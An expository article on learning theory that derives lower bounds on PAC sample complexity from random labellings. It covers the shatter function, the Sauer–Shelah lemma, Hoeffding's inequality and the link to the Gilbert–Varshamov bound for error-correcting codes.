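# Lower bounds on PAC sample complexity from random labellings

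## PAC learning, dichotomies and the shatter function

Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning is a mathematical model of learning from examples. A learner receives some points, each with a yes/no label, and returns a rule for labelling points it has not seen. The points can be anything, such as patients, e-mails or positions on a line. The question is how many labelled examples the learner needs before its rule is reliable.

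An upper bound on sample complexity is a number of examples that is certainly enough, and one proves it by exhibiting a learner that succeeds with that many. A lower bound is a number of examples below which no learner can succeed, whatever its method or running time. This is awkward to prove because nobody can check all possible learners one at a time. One family of proofs avoids this by labelling points with fair coin flips and counting the label patterns that a given set of rules can produce. The counting relies on a few definitions, most of them older than the PAC model.

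### The PAC guarantee

Let D be a probability distribution over a fixed set of points. The learner's examples are m independent draws from D, each with its label. A hypothesis is a rule that gives every point the label 0 or 1, and the hypothesis class H is the set of hypotheses under consideration. The error of a hypothesis is the probability that it gets the label of one further draw from D wrong. The same distribution supplies the examples and determines the error, so mislabelling a whole region adds almost nothing to the error if points drawn from D almost never fall there.

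A learner is any function that takes a finite list of labelled points and returns a hypothesis. The definition goes back to Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984), which also required the learner to run in polynomial time. *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1989) dropped that requirement from its basic definition. Its learner need not even be computable, and it may return a hypothesis outside H. Lower bounds on the number of examples use this broader definition, so they apply to learners regardless of running time.

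The PAC guarantee allows an error of up to ε (the "approximately" in the name) and a failure probability of up to δ (the "probably"). The failure probability δ must be nonzero because the sample may be unlucky. For example, all m draws could be the same point. A learner meets the guarantee with m examples if, for every distribution, its hypothesis has error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The sample complexity of H is the smallest m with which some learner meets the guarantee.

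Blumer and colleagues illustrate this with men of "medium build", defined as weighing between 150 and 185 pounds and standing between 5'4" and 6'0", which is a rectangle on a chart of weight against height. The learner is told that the right answer is an upright rectangle but not which one, and it receives randomly chosen men with correct labels. A simple learner returns the smallest upright rectangle that contains all the positive examples. That rectangle lies inside the true one, so it can misclassify only men who fall between the two.

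We can bound the gap between the learner's rectangle and the true one by laying a strip along the inside of each side of the true rectangle, just wide enough to hold probability ε/4. (If the true rectangle holds less than ε in total, the error is less than ε whatever the sample.) If the sample contains a man in each strip, the learner's rectangle reaches into all four, so the gap lies within them and the error is at most ε. The probability that all m examples miss a given strip is at most (1 − ε/4)^m ≤ e^(−εm/4). The probability that they miss at least one of the four is at most four times that, which is at most δ once m reaches (4/ε) ln(4/δ). For an error of 10 per cent and a failure probability of 5 per cent, the formula gives 176 men.

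So 176 examples are enough. The calculation doesn't show whether 100 or 20 would also be enough, because a better learner or a tighter analysis of the same learner might bring the number down. Showing that a given number of examples is too few requires a lower bound.

The PAC guarantee requires a single learner to work for every distribution, so a proof that m examples are too few must find, for each learner, a distribution on which it fails. This distribution may depend on the learner. The lower bound concerns the worst case, and a learner may still succeed with m examples on other distributions. For instance, a single example is enough if D puts all its weight on one point.

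The medium-build problem is realizable, meaning that some hypothesis in H makes no errors. Real problems seldom are. Two men of the same height and weight may get different labels, and then no rectangle is perfect and no learner can guarantee an error near zero. The agnostic setting drops the realizability assumption and compares the learner's error with that of the best hypothesis in H. The difference, called the excess error, must be at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. If the best rectangle errs on 8 per cent of men and the learner's rectangle on 11 per cent, the excess error is 3 percentage points. Realizable problems are the special case in which the best error is zero, so a lower bound for the realizable setting also holds for the agnostic one, though the agnostic setting may well need more examples.

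### Dichotomies and shattering

Most classes of interest, such as the class of all rectangles, are infinite, so counting their hypotheses is useless. But the learner sees only finitely many points, and many hypotheses label those points identically. For example, a rule that assigns 1 to every number from 1.2 upwards and a rule that does so from 1.7 upwards both label the points 1, 2 and 3 as 0, 1 and 1. Seldin's textbook *Machine Learning* (2026) describes the sample as dividing an infinite class into finitely many groups, where the data can favour one group over another but give no reason to prefer one hypothesis to another within the same group.

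A dichotomy is a pattern of 0/1 labels that some hypothesis in H produces on a given set of points. There are 2^n possible patterns on n points, and H may produce all of them or only a few. The shatter function π_H(n) is the largest number of dichotomies that H produces on any n points. Many authors, including Seldin, call it the growth function. H shatters a set of n points if it produces all 2^n patterns on that set. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension d is the size of the largest set that H shatters, or infinite if H shatters sets of every size.

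Seldin points out that the word "largest" in the definition of π_H needs care. One arrangement of n points with v dichotomies shows that π_H(n) is at least v, but showing that it is at most v requires an argument that covers every arrangement. Half-planes, for example, label everything on one side of a straight line 1 and everything on the other side 0. Three points in a row admit only 6 patterns, since no line separates the middle point from the outer two. Three points at the corners of a triangle admit all 8, so π_H(3) = 8. For the same reason, one shattered set of size k proves that the VC dimension is at least k, while proving that it is below k requires showing that no set of size k is shattered.

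### Three classes worked out

Thresholds on a line are the simplest case. A threshold rule labels x with 1 if x ≥ a and with 0 otherwise. When n points are sorted from left to right, every labelling is a block of 0s followed by a block of 1s. The number of 1s can be anything from 0 to n, so there are n + 1 dichotomies. Thresholds can give a single point either label, but they cannot give two points all four combinations of labels, because no threshold labels the left point 1 and the right point 0. The VC dimension is therefore 1.

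An interval rule labels the points between two ends 1 and all others 0. On n sorted points, it produces either a single unbroken run of 1s or no 1s. Each run starts in one of the n + 1 gaps around the points and ends in a later one, so there are n(n + 1)/2 possible runs. Including the pattern with no 1s, the total is n(n + 1)/2 + 1. Intervals produce all 4 possible patterns on two points but only 7 of the 8 on three, since they can't produce 1, 0, 1. The VC dimension is therefore 2.

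For half-planes, take n points in the plane and add a point p so that no three of the points lie on a line. Every old pattern extends to p in at least one way. It extends in both ways exactly when some line through p already realizes it, since shifting that line slightly puts p on either side. The number of patterns therefore grows by the number of ways in which lines through p can divide the n old points. A line rotated a full turn about p passes each old point twice and changes the pattern each time, giving 2n patterns. Hence π_H(n + 1) = π_H(n) + 2n, and since π_H(1) = 2, π_H(n) = n² − n + 2. Sets with three points on a line have fewer patterns. Thomas Cover proved the general formula for any number of dimensions in 1965; as set out in *Linear separability* (2015), it reduces to the same expression in the plane.

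The formula gives 8 patterns for three points, which is all of them, but only 14 of the 16 possible patterns for four. When the four points are the corners of a square, the two missing patterns give diagonally opposite corners the same label and neighbouring corners different ones. The VC dimension of half-planes is therefore 3. Sutherland (2025) proves in *Growth Functions and VC Dimension* that linear separators in k dimensions have VC dimension k + 1.

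| Class | π_H(n) | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 | n = 100 | VC dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | n + 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 101 | 1 |
| Intervals | n(n + 1)/2 + 1 | 4 | 7 | 11 | 5,051 | 2 |
| Half-planes | n² − n + 2 | 4 | 8 | 14 | 9,902 | 3 |
| All labellings | 2^n | 4 | 8 | 16 | 1.3 × 10^30 | infinite |

Natural classes fall in the bottom row. The class of finite unions of intervals, with no limit on the number of intervals, produces every pattern on every finite set. The class of all convex polygons in the plane produces every pattern on some set of each finite size, because one can put any number of points on a circle and draw a polygon through just those labelled 1.

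### The Sauer–Shelah lemma

In the table the shatter function either equals 2^n for ever or falls away from it and then grows only as a polynomial. The Sauer–Shelah lemma says that every class behaves in one of these two ways. If H has VC dimension d, then

π_H(n) ≤ C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d),

where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of n. The right-hand side is the number of subsets of n points with at most d members.

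That reading of the sum also gives a short proof of the lemma. Sutherland derives it from a stronger result due to Alain Pajor, which states that the number of dichotomies a class produces on any finite set S is at most the number of subsets of S that the class shatters. The lemma follows because H shatters no subset with more than d members.

The proof of Pajor's statement is by induction on the number of dichotomies. If there is only one, H shatters the empty set, because any hypothesis produces its single (empty) labelling. If there are two or more, some point x in S gets the label 0 from some hypotheses and 1 from others, and we split H accordingly into H₀ and H₁. Every dichotomy of H₀ on S differs from every dichotomy of H₁ at x, so the two counts add up to the count for H. By induction, each half shatters at least as many subsets as it has dichotomies. None of these subsets contains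 x, because the label of x is constant within each half. H shatters every subset that either half shatters. A subset T that both halves shatter counts twice in the sum, but H also shatters T ∪ {x}, because H₀ produces every labelling of T with x labelled 0 and H₁ produces every labelling of T with x labelled 1. H therefore shatters at least as many subsets as the two halves' counts combined, which is at least its number of dichotomies. For example, thresholds on two points produce three dichotomies (00, 01 and 11) and shatter three subsets, the empty set and the two single points.

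For n ≥ d the sum is at most (en/d)^d. Sutherland's derivation multiplies the i-th term by (n/d)^(d−i), which is at least 1, and then extends the sum to i = n. By the binomial theorem, the result equals (n/d)^d (1 + d/n)^n, and the last factor is at most e^d.

On n = 100 points, a class of VC dimension d = 10 produces at most about 1.9 × 10^13 of the 2^100 ≈ 1.3 × 10^30 possible labellings. A labelling by fair coin flips therefore has less than a 2 in 10^17 chance of matching some hypothesis in the class on every point, even if the class is infinite. The looser bound (en/d)^d gives 2.2 × 10^14, more than ten times as many labellings, but the difference matters little in arguments that use only the logarithm of the count. The natural logarithms are 30.6 for the exact binomial sum, 33.0 for the looser bound and 69.3 for all labellings.

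The Sauer–Shelah bound is the best possible in terms of n and d alone. The class of all rules that label at most d points 1 has VC dimension d and meets the bound exactly, as do thresholds and intervals. Half-planes have VC dimension 3, for which the bound on 100 points is 166,751 dichotomies, but they produce at most 9,902. The VC dimension therefore gives less information than the shatter function, and a proof that uses the actual count can give a better result than one that uses only d.

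### Where the notions came from

The combinatorics came from statistical work in Moscow. Vapnik and Chervonenkis had drafted their results by July 1966 and announced them in a short note in 1968. Bottou's *In hindsight* (2013) points out that the note already defines the growth function and computes it for three families, including half-spaces, but does not single out the quantity now called the VC dimension. The note states the polynomial bound without proof, probably for lack of space. The proof appeared in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities* (Vapnik and Chervonenkis, 1971). Vapnik and Chervonenkis wanted to estimate the probabilities of a whole family of events from one sample, and they used the growth function to determine when this works. Their bound has one more term than the lemma above, C(n, d + 1).

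Norbert Sauer published the sharper form in 1972. The only motivation his paper gives is a question that Paul Erdős had passed on to him. Léon Bottou, who later wrote to Sauer about it, reports in *On the Vapnik-Chevonenkis-Sauer lemma* that Erdős raised the question on a visit to Calgary and that Sauer no longer remembered the context. Bottou suspects that Erdős had heard of the theorem stated without proof in the Soviet note, which is plausible but a guess. Shelah, who wanted the result for mathematical logic, stated it in *A Combinatorial Problem; Stability and Order for Models and Theories* (1972) as joint work with Micha Perles, adding that Sauer had proved it later and independently.

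Valiant's 1984 model came from computer science and had a somewhat different setup. Its learner draws only positive examples and, for some classes, can also query an oracle. A single parameter h bounds both the error and the failure probability by 1/h, though Valiant remarks that two separate parameters would be more precise. Blumer and colleagues connected the model to Vapnik and Chervonenkis's work in Moscow. They proved that, apart from some trivial cases and under a mild technical condition, a class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. Any learner that returns a hypothesis from H consistent with all its examples succeeds once m reaches the larger of (4/ε) log₂(2/δ) and (8d/ε) log₂(13/ε). The VC dimension also gives a lower bound on the number of examples needed. For upright rectangles, whose VC dimension is 4, the formula gives 2,248 examples at the tolerances for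 which the four-strip argument gave 176.

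## Why every hypothesis errs on about half of a random labelling

Suppose we label each of n distinct points 0 or 1 by flipping a fair coin. The labels are unrelated to the points, so there is nothing to learn from them. A rich hypothesis class may still contain a hypothesis that matches most of the labels by chance. The best hypothesis's accuracy depends on the number of dichotomies the class produces on the n points. If the logarithm of that number is small compared with n, even the best hypothesis does little better than guessing.

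The error of a hypothesis here is the fraction of the n points on which its label differs from the random label. This is the PAC definition of error when the distribution D is uniform over the n points.

### One pattern, chosen before the flips

If we fix a dichotomy before flipping the coins, each coin disagrees with it with probability 1/2, whether the dichotomy has a 0 or a 1 at that point. The flips are independent, so the disagreements are too. The number of errors therefore has the same distribution as the number of heads in n flips, whichever dichotomy we fixed. On 100 points, the dichotomy makes 50 errors on average, and between 40 and 60 about 96 per cent of the time.

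The proof needs to know how rarely a pattern does much better than that. Hoeffding's inequality gives an answer for any independent quantities X₁, …, X_n that lie between 0 and 1 and have the same mean μ. For every t > 0, the probability that their average is μ − t or less is at most e^(−2nt²), and the same bound holds for an average of μ + t or more. For coin-flip labels, μ = 1/2 and the average is the error of the pattern, so

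P(error ≤ 1/2 − t) ≤ e^(−2nt²).

The inequality comes from Wassily Hoeffding's 1963 paper *Probability Inequalities for Sums of Bounded Random Variables*. Bentkus (2004), in *On Hoeffding's inequalities*, reports that nobody improved on Hoeffding's bounds until 1995, when Michel Talagrand inserted missing factors into two of them.

The proof for fair coins is short. Let Z be n/2 minus the number of errors. Z is a sum of n independent terms, each +1/2 where the pattern agrees with the coin and −1/2 where it disagrees. An error of at most 1/2 − t means Z ≥ nt. For any λ > 0 this is the same as e^(λZ) ≥ e^(λnt). Markov's inequality states that a non-negative quantity reaches a level c with probability at most its mean divided by c, since otherwise the occasions on which it reaches c would by themselves push the mean too high. Hence

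P(Z ≥ nt) ≤ e^(−λnt) · E[e^(λZ)],

where E denotes the mean. The terms of Z are independent, so the mean of the product is the product of the means, and E[e^(λZ)] = ((e^(λ/2) + e^(−λ/2))/2)^n.

The inequality (e^x + e^(−x))/2 ≤ e^(x²/2) holds because the coefficient of x^(2k) in the power series is 1/(2k)! on the left and 1/(2^k k!) on the right, which is at least as large. Putting x = λ/2 gives E[e^(λZ)] ≤ e^(nλ²/8), so the probability is at most e^(nλ²/8 − λnt). Choosing λ = 4t minimizes this bound, giving e^(−2nt²).

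Seldin proves the general case the same way, replacing the comparison of power series with a lemma about bounded quantities, and stresses how much the result depends on independence. If a single coin flip set the labels of all n points, the all-0 pattern would have error 0 half the time, however large n was.

The bound needs to shrink exponentially in n because the next step multiplies it by the number of dichotomies, which may be 10^13 or 10^23. Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the variance, is easier to prove, but its bound shrinks like 1/n. For the probability of 20 errors or fewer on 100 points, Chebyshev's inequality gives a bound of 2.8 per cent and Hoeffding's gives 1.5 × 10^(−8). The exact value is 5.6 × 10^(−10).

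### All patterns at once

Hoeffding's inequality does not apply directly to the hypothesis that fits the labels best, because that hypothesis depends on the flips and the inequality requires a pattern that does not. We can instead bound the probability that at least one pattern does well.

The union bound, also called Boole's inequality, states that the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. The sum counts an outcome once for every event it belongs to, while the probability that at least one event happens counts it only once. Suppose 1,000 people each flip a coin ten times. Each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of ten heads, so the chance that somebody gets ten heads is at most 1,000/1,024, or 98 per cent. The true figure is 62 per cent, because the sum counts an outcome with several winners once for each winner. Bloch, Davenport and Romberg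 (2024) point out in *Measuring "richness" in H* that the two sides are equal only when no two of the events can happen together.

The bound does not require the events to be independent. This is essential because the same random labels determine every hypothesis's errors. For instance, if h and g give opposite labels everywhere, their errors always add up to 1.

Hypotheses that produce the same dichotomy on the n points err on the same points under every labelling, so the union bound needs only one term for each dichotomy, and there are at most π_H(n) of those. A union bound over individual hypotheses would be useless for an infinite class, since the sum would have infinitely many equal terms.

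This argument is simple because the points are fixed and the error is measured only on them. Upper-bound proofs are harder at this stage. In *Sample Complexity Bounds in Agnostic Case via Growth Function*, lecture notes from the University of British Columbia, the error is a probability under D, so two hypotheses that label the sample identically can have different errors. The notes therefore draw a second sample of the same size and compare the errors on the two samples, and only then take a union bound over labellings, now of twice as many points.

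### The random-labelling theorem

Putting the two inequalities together gives the result on which the lower-bound proofs rest. For any n distinct points with fair-coin labels, and any t > 0,

P(some hypothesis in H has error ≤ 1/2 − t) ≤ π_H(n) · e^(−2nt²).

Thresholds on a line produce 101 dichotomies on 100 points. With t = 0.2 the right-hand side is 101 × e^(−8), or about 0.034. So with probability at least 96 per cent, every threshold rule gets more than 30 of the 100 labels wrong.

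Whenever the product is below 1, there is a positive probability that every hypothesis has error above 1/2 − t, so at least one of the 2^n labellings has this property. This argument is an example of the probabilistic method. It does not identify the labelling, but if the product is far below 1, almost any sequence of coin flips will produce one.

Setting the product equal to 1 and solving for t gives the deviation threshold

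t = √(ln π_H(n) / 2n).

For any larger deviation the product is below 1 and the argument goes through. To get a statement that holds with probability at least 1 − δ, set the product equal to δ instead. Every hypothesis then has error above

1/2 − √((ln π_H(n) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

Higher confidence adds little, because the failure probability enters only through its logarithm. A failure probability of 5 per cent adds 3.0 to ln π_H(n), and one in a million adds 13.8.

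The same deviation threshold, t, also applies on average over labellings. Learning theorists measure the richness of a class by its Rademacher complexity, which lecture slides from UBC introduce as how well the classifiers can fit random labels. If labels are written as −1 and +1, the average product of a hypothesis's labels and the random labels is 1 minus twice the hypothesis's error. The Rademacher complexity on n points is the mean, over random labellings, of the largest such average in the class. Massart's lemma bounds it above by √(2 ln π_H(n) / n), which is exactly 2t. The lowest error in the class is therefore at least 1/2 − t on average over all labellings. For some labelling, the lowest error must be at least as high as this average, which settles the borderline case where the product equals 1.

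Massart's lemma now follows. Each dichotomy has its own Z, and e^(λ·max Z) is at most the sum of all the e^(λZ), so the mean of e^(λ·max Z) is at most π_H(n) · e^(nλ²/8). Since the exponential of a mean never exceeds the mean of the exponential, taking logarithms shows that the mean of max Z is at most (ln π_H(n))/λ + nλ/8. The λ that minimises this bound makes it n times the threshold.

The guaranteed error is higher on a set of points with fewer than π_H(n) dichotomies. For half-planes on 100 points in general position, the threshold is 0.21 and the guaranteed error is 0.29. If the 100 points lie on one line, a half-plane can only split them into a left and a right part, which gives 200 dichotomies, a threshold of 0.16 and a guaranteed error of 0.34.

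Some labellings are worse than random ones. If n is even and n points on a line are labelled 1, 0, 1, 0, … in order, every threshold rule makes at least n/2 errors. A rule that switches from 0 to 1 after the first k points makes exactly n/2 errors if k is even and n/2 + 1 if k is odd. For 100 points, the error rate is therefore at least 0.5, while the theorem gives a lower bound of only 0.35.

Discrepancy theory, a branch of combinatorics, studies this difference by colouring points red and blue so that every set in a given family contains nearly as many of one colour as of the other. *Discrepancy Theory* (Bansal and Nikolov, 2026) uses Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound to show that, with probability at least one half, a random colouring of n points keeps the imbalance of every set within a constant times √(n log(2N)), where N is the number of sets. This is the random-labelling argument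 with sets in place of hypotheses. Bansal and Nikolov treat it as the starting point, and much of the subject consists of constructing colourings with less imbalance than random ones. Random labels are usually enough for lower bounds on sample complexity, and they have the advantage that a learner who sees some of them learns nothing about the rest.

### Why one half is the ceiling

No argument of this kind can guarantee an error above 1/2, because a learner that labels each point by a fair coin flip has expected error 1/2 whatever the true labels are. The best hypothesis in a class also has error at most 1/2 if the class contains some h and its opposite, which swaps every 0 and 1, because the errors of the two add up to 1. Half-planes always come in such pairs. Threshold rules mostly do not, but on any finite set of points one threshold rule labels every point 0 and another labels every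 point 1, so these two are opposites on that set.

If a class doesn't contain the opposite of each of its hypotheses, even its best hypothesis can have an error above 1/2 on some labellings. For example, if the only hypothesis labels everything 0 and every coin lands heads, giving the label 1, the error is 1. But any single hypothesis has an error of at most 1/2 on at least half of all labellings, by the symmetry between heads and tails. So for a class of one hypothesis, a lower bound on the error above 1/2 would fail at least half the time.

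### The numbers for VC dimension 10

The theorem requires only an upper bound on the number of dichotomies, and the Sauer–Shelah lemma gives one for any class of known VC dimension d. The table uses the exact sum C(n,0) + … + C(n,10), so it applies to every class of VC dimension 10, finite or infinite.

| n | Dichotomies, at most | Natural logarithm | Deviation threshold t | Some labelling leaves every error at least | With probability 95%, every error exceeds |
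|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.9 × 10^13 | 30.6 | 0.391 | 0.109 | 0.090 |
| 1,000 | 2.7 × 10^23 | 53.9 | 0.164 | 0.336 | 0.331 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 × 10^33 | 77.0 | 0.062 | 0.438 | 0.437 |
| 100,000 | 2.8 × 10^43 | 100.0 | 0.022 | 0.478 | 0.477 |

On 1,000 points there is a labelling on which every hypothesis in the class makes at least 336 mistakes, even though the class may produce more than 10^23 different patterns there. There are 2^1000 possible labellings, or about 10^301, so the patterns are far too few for a typical labelling to be close to any of them.

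Each tenfold increase in n multiplies the number of dichotomies by about 10^10, which adds roughly 23 to the logarithm, while the denominator 2n grows tenfold. The threshold therefore falls slightly more slowly than 1/√n. Between the last two rows it shrinks by a factor of 2.8, compared with 3.2 for 1/√n. The last column barely differs from the one before it, so from 1,000 points onwards an ordinary random labelling has nearly the same guarantee as the labelling that exists by the theorem.

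The simpler bound (en/d)^d on the number of dichotomies shows that the threshold is at most √(d ln(en/d) / 2n), which depends on n and d only through the ratio n/d. For any d, this upper bound is 0.41 with ten points per unit of VC dimension, 0.17 with a hundred and 0.063 with a thousand. The table covers only how well a class can fit a given set of labels, not how many examples a learner needs.

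### Shattered sets

The theorem had better not promise any error on a shattered set, because there some hypothesis fits every labelling exactly. It doesn't. If H produces all 2^n patterns, then ln π_H(n) = n ln 2, and the threshold is

√(n ln 2 / 2n) = √(ln 2 / 2) ≈ 0.59,

whatever the value of n. The guaranteed error is 0.50 − 0.59, a negative number, which is true of any hypothesis and tells us nothing. For a class of infinite VC dimension, the bound therefore stays empty however many points we label.

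The bound is nontrivial only if the threshold is below 1/2, which requires ln π_H(n) < n/2, or fewer than about 1.65^n patterns. For d = 10, the Sauer–Shelah sum first meets this condition at n = 44. For n between 11 and 43, the class cannot produce all labellings, so some labelling forces every hypothesis to make at least one mistake, but the theorem does not show this. This gap comes from the inequalities in the proof. Counting exactly how many labellings lie close to each dichotomy, as coding theorists do in the Gilbert–Varshamov argument, narrows it.

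Blais, Ferreira Pinto and Harms (2020), in *VC Dimension and Distribution-Free Sample-Based Testing*, show that when Kd points are labelled at random, every hypothesis has error above some small positive constant, except with a probability that falls exponentially in d. Here K is any constant with K ln 2 > 1 + ln K, which holds from K ≈ 3.06 upwards. Hoeffding's inequality, with the same bound (en/d)^d on the number of dichotomies, needs about 5.4 points per unit of VC dimension. But their constant is far below one half, whereas with Hoeffding's inequality the lower bound on the error approaches one half as n grows.

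Blais and colleagues used the result to study testing rather than learning. A tester receives labelled examples and must decide whether the labels come from some hypothesis in H or from a function far from all of them. It need not find the hypothesis, so testing might take far fewer examples than learning. Suppose that some set of at least 5d points has every d of its points shattered, as happens with half-spaces and points in general position. The whole set is labelled at random, and the tester's examples are drawn from a distribution on part of it, with no point too rare. If the distribution covers at most d points, some hypothesis fits the labels exactly and the tester must accept. If it covers more than about 3d, the labels are almost certainly far from every hypothesis and the tester must reject.

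A working tester could therefore tell distributions on few points from distributions on many, and statisticians already knew that this takes on the order of d/log d examples. So testing half-spaces in k dimensions needs at least on the order of k/log k examples when the permitted error is a small constant. Learning them to constant error takes on the order of k examples, so testing instead of learning reduces the number of examples by at most a logarithmic factor.

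## The Gilbert–Varshamov argument in coding theory and in learning

In 1952 Edgar Gilbert used a counting argument to show that good error-correcting codes exist. The random-labelling theorem rests on the same count. Coding theorists usually count more exactly than Hoeffding's inequality allows, and they repeat the count to get a large set of strings that are all far from one another.

### Gilbert's greedy step

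Suppose a sender transmits a string of n bits over a line that flips some of them. Sender and receiver agree beforehand on a set of permitted strings, the codewords, and the receiver decodes each received string as the nearest codeword. The Hamming distance between two strings is the number of positions in which they differ. If every two codewords differ in more than r positions, the receiver recovers the right one whenever the line flips at most r/2 bits. Each transmitted string can carry more information when there are more codewords, so we want as many as possible for a given r.

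The Hamming ball of radius r around a string contains all strings within distance r of it. Its volume is

V(n, r) = C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,r),

because picking a string in the ball means picking at most r positions to flip. This is the sum in the Sauer–Shelah lemma, with r in place of d.

Gilbert's construction starts with any string and keeps adding strings that lie outside the balls of radius r around all the codewords so far. The balls around M codewords contain at most M · V(n, r) strings. As long as this is below 2^n, some string lies outside every ball and can join the code. The final code therefore has at least 2^n / V(n, r) codewords.

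For n = 7 and r = 2, each ball contains 1 + 7 + 21 = 29 of the 128 strings, so the code has at least 5 members. Richard Hamming's code for this case has 16, which is the maximum because the balls of radius 1 around the codewords contain 8 strings each and do not overlap.

The construction is impractical. Guruswami, Rudra and Sudan (2014), in *What Can and Cannot Be Done-I*, note that a string stays ruled out once it has been ruled out, so one pass through all 2^n strings is enough, but that this still takes exponential time. The resulting code need not have any structure, and storing it can take exponential space.

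### The entropy function

A simpler expression shows how the volume grows with n. The binary entropy function is

h(p) = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p)),

which rises from 0 at p = 0 to 1 at p = 1/2. For r ≤ n/2,

V(n, r) ≤ 2^(h(r/n)·n).

The proof uses n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p = r/n. A particular sequence with i ≤ r heads has probability p^i (1 − p)^(n−i). Since heads are no more likely than tails, this is at least p^r (1 − p)^(n−r), which equals 2^(−h(p)·n). There are V(n, r) sequences with at most r heads, and their probabilities add up to at most 1, so V(n, r) ≤ 2^(h(p)·n).

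Gilbert's code therefore has at least 2^((1 − h(r/n))·n) codewords. The rate of a code is the base-2 logarithm of its size, divided by n, which is roughly the share of the transmitted bits that carry information. The Gilbert–Varshamov bound is the statement that codes of rate 1 − h(r/n) exist. For example, h(0.1) = 0.469, so any two codewords can differ in more than a tenth of their positions while 53 per cent of the bits carry information.

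### Varshamov's linear codes

Rom Varshamov reached the same rate in 1957 for linear codes, in which the bitwise sum of two codewords (with 1 + 1 = 0) is also a codeword. *Lecture 15* (Rudra and Nguyen, 2007) proves this result by drawing k strings of n fair random bits each and encoding a k-bit message as the sum of the strings at the positions where the message has a 1. The codeword of each nonzero message is then a uniformly random string, like a random labelling.

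The distance between two codewords is the number of 1s in their sum, which is itself a codeword, so it is enough that no nonzero message gets a string with r or fewer 1s. Each nonzero message gets such a string with probability V(n, r)/2^n. There are 2^k − 1 nonzero messages, so by the union bound a suitable code exists whenever (2^k − 1) · V(n, r) < 2^n.

*Gilbert–Varshamov Bound*, in the Lean proof library TCSlib, gives a computer-checked version of this proof that counts matrices. Each choice of the k random strings is one matrix, and when k is small enough, there are fewer bad matrices than there are matrices in total.

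Nobody has since found binary codes with a better rate for long strings, according to *Binary code rate bounds via classical–quantum channels* (2026). The known improvements increase the number of codewords without improving the rate in the limit. *Asymptotic Improvement of the Gilbert-Varshamov Bound on the Size of Binary Codes* (Jiang and Vardy, 2004) increases the number by a factor of order n, which adds only about log₂ n bits to a message, so the gain in rate tends to zero as n grows. For linear codes, *Improvement of the Gilbert-Varshamov Bound for Linear Codes and Quantum Codes* (2026) gains a factor of order √n by replacing the union bound with inclusion–exclusion, which corrects for matrices that are bad for several messages at once.

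Known upper bounds do not rule out codes with higher rates than Gilbert–Varshamov guarantees. For codewords that differ in at least a quarter of their positions, the Gilbert–Varshamov rate is 0.189, while a classic upper bound from 1977 is 0.355. In 2026 an internal model at OpenAI found exponentially smaller upper bounds on the size of binary codes at every minimum distance (OpenAI, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*).

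### The hard labelling as the next codeword

The dichotomies of H on n points are strings of n bits, so we can put them in the place of the codewords. A hypothesis makes at most r errors on a labelling exactly when the labelling lies in the ball of radius r around its dichotomy. If

π_H(n) · V(n, r) < 2^n,

some labelling lies outside every ball, and every hypothesis in H makes more than r errors on it. This hard labelling is the string that Gilbert's next step would add. The dichotomies need not be far apart themselves, since the step uses only their number.

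A random labelling falls in a given ball with probability V(n, r)/2^n. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the same probability by e^(−2nt²), where t = 1/2 − r/n. It is therefore a bound on the volume of a Hamming ball, and a slightly weaker one than the entropy bound. Written as a power of e, the entropy bound on the probability has the exponent −n times

2t² + (4/3)t⁴ + (32/15)t⁶ + …,

in which every term is positive. Hoeffding's inequality keeps only the first.

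The other terms disappear when the proof of Hoeffding's inequality replaces (e^(λ/2) + e^(−λ/2))/2 with the simpler e^(λ²/8). If we skip that step and choose the best λ, which is ln((1 + 2t)/(1 − 2t)), we get the entropy bound exactly. *The Rate of the Delsarte Bound for Binary Codes and Spheres* (2026) includes this identity in a remark on the Gilbert–Varshamov exponent.

The more exact counts matter most when n is small. For a class of VC dimension 10 on 100 points, Hoeffding's inequality gives a labelling on which every hypothesis makes at least 11 mistakes. The entropy bound raises this to 14, and summing the binomial coefficients raises it to 15. On 1,000 points, Hoeffding's inequality gives 336 mistakes and the entropy bound 338, so the more exact counts add little.

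The exact count also gives a nontrivial lower bound on mistakes for this class between 11 and 43 points, where Hoeffding's inequality gave none. A ball of radius 0 contains one string, so the argument forces at least one mistake whenever π_H(n) < 2^n, which holds from n = 11 onwards. On a shattered set, π_H(n) = 2^n, and the argument correctly forces no mistakes.

### One far string or many

A hard labelling is a single string far from every string in a fixed set, the dichotomies of H. It exists because the balls around the dichotomies don't cover all the strings. A code is a packing, a set of strings that are all far from one another. Gilbert's construction connects the two problems by building a code one string at a time, each far from those already chosen, until the balls around the codewords cover all the strings. *Exponential decay of intersection volume with applications on list-decodability*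 (2021) accordingly presents the Gilbert–Varshamov bound as a case of the sphere-covering bound.

The two problems also share the deviation threshold. A linear code of rate R has 2^(Rn) codewords. Putting this number in place of π_H(n) in t = √(ln π_H(n) / 2n) gives

t = √(R ln 2 / 2) ≈ 0.59 √R,

and random linear codes of low rate do have codewords that differ in about a fraction 1/2 − t of their positions. Doron, Mosheiff and Wootters (2024), in *When Do Low-Rate Concatenated Codes Approach The Gilbert–Varshamov Bound?*, state this as distance 1/2 − O(ε) at rate ε², and describe the construction of explicit codes that do as well as a major challenge. Maeda and Kondo (2026), in *Concatenated Codes with One Inner Code*, match the constant 0.59 at low rates with codes that combine random choices with algebraic structure.

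One half is the upper limit on the relative distance of large packings, as it is on the error on random labels. If every two codewords differ in at least n/2 positions, there are at most 2n codewords. Kopparty, Feng and Zhang (2022, *Lecture 2*) prove this result, the Plotkin bound, by turning codewords into vectors that never form an acute angle.

### The packing that statisticians use

Many lower bounds in statistics begin with a packing, a set of possible truths that an estimator has to tell apart. The usual packing has at least e^(n/8) patterns of n bits, every two of which differ in at least n/4 places. The Varshamov–Gilbert lemma, as statisticians often call it, guarantees that such a packing exists.

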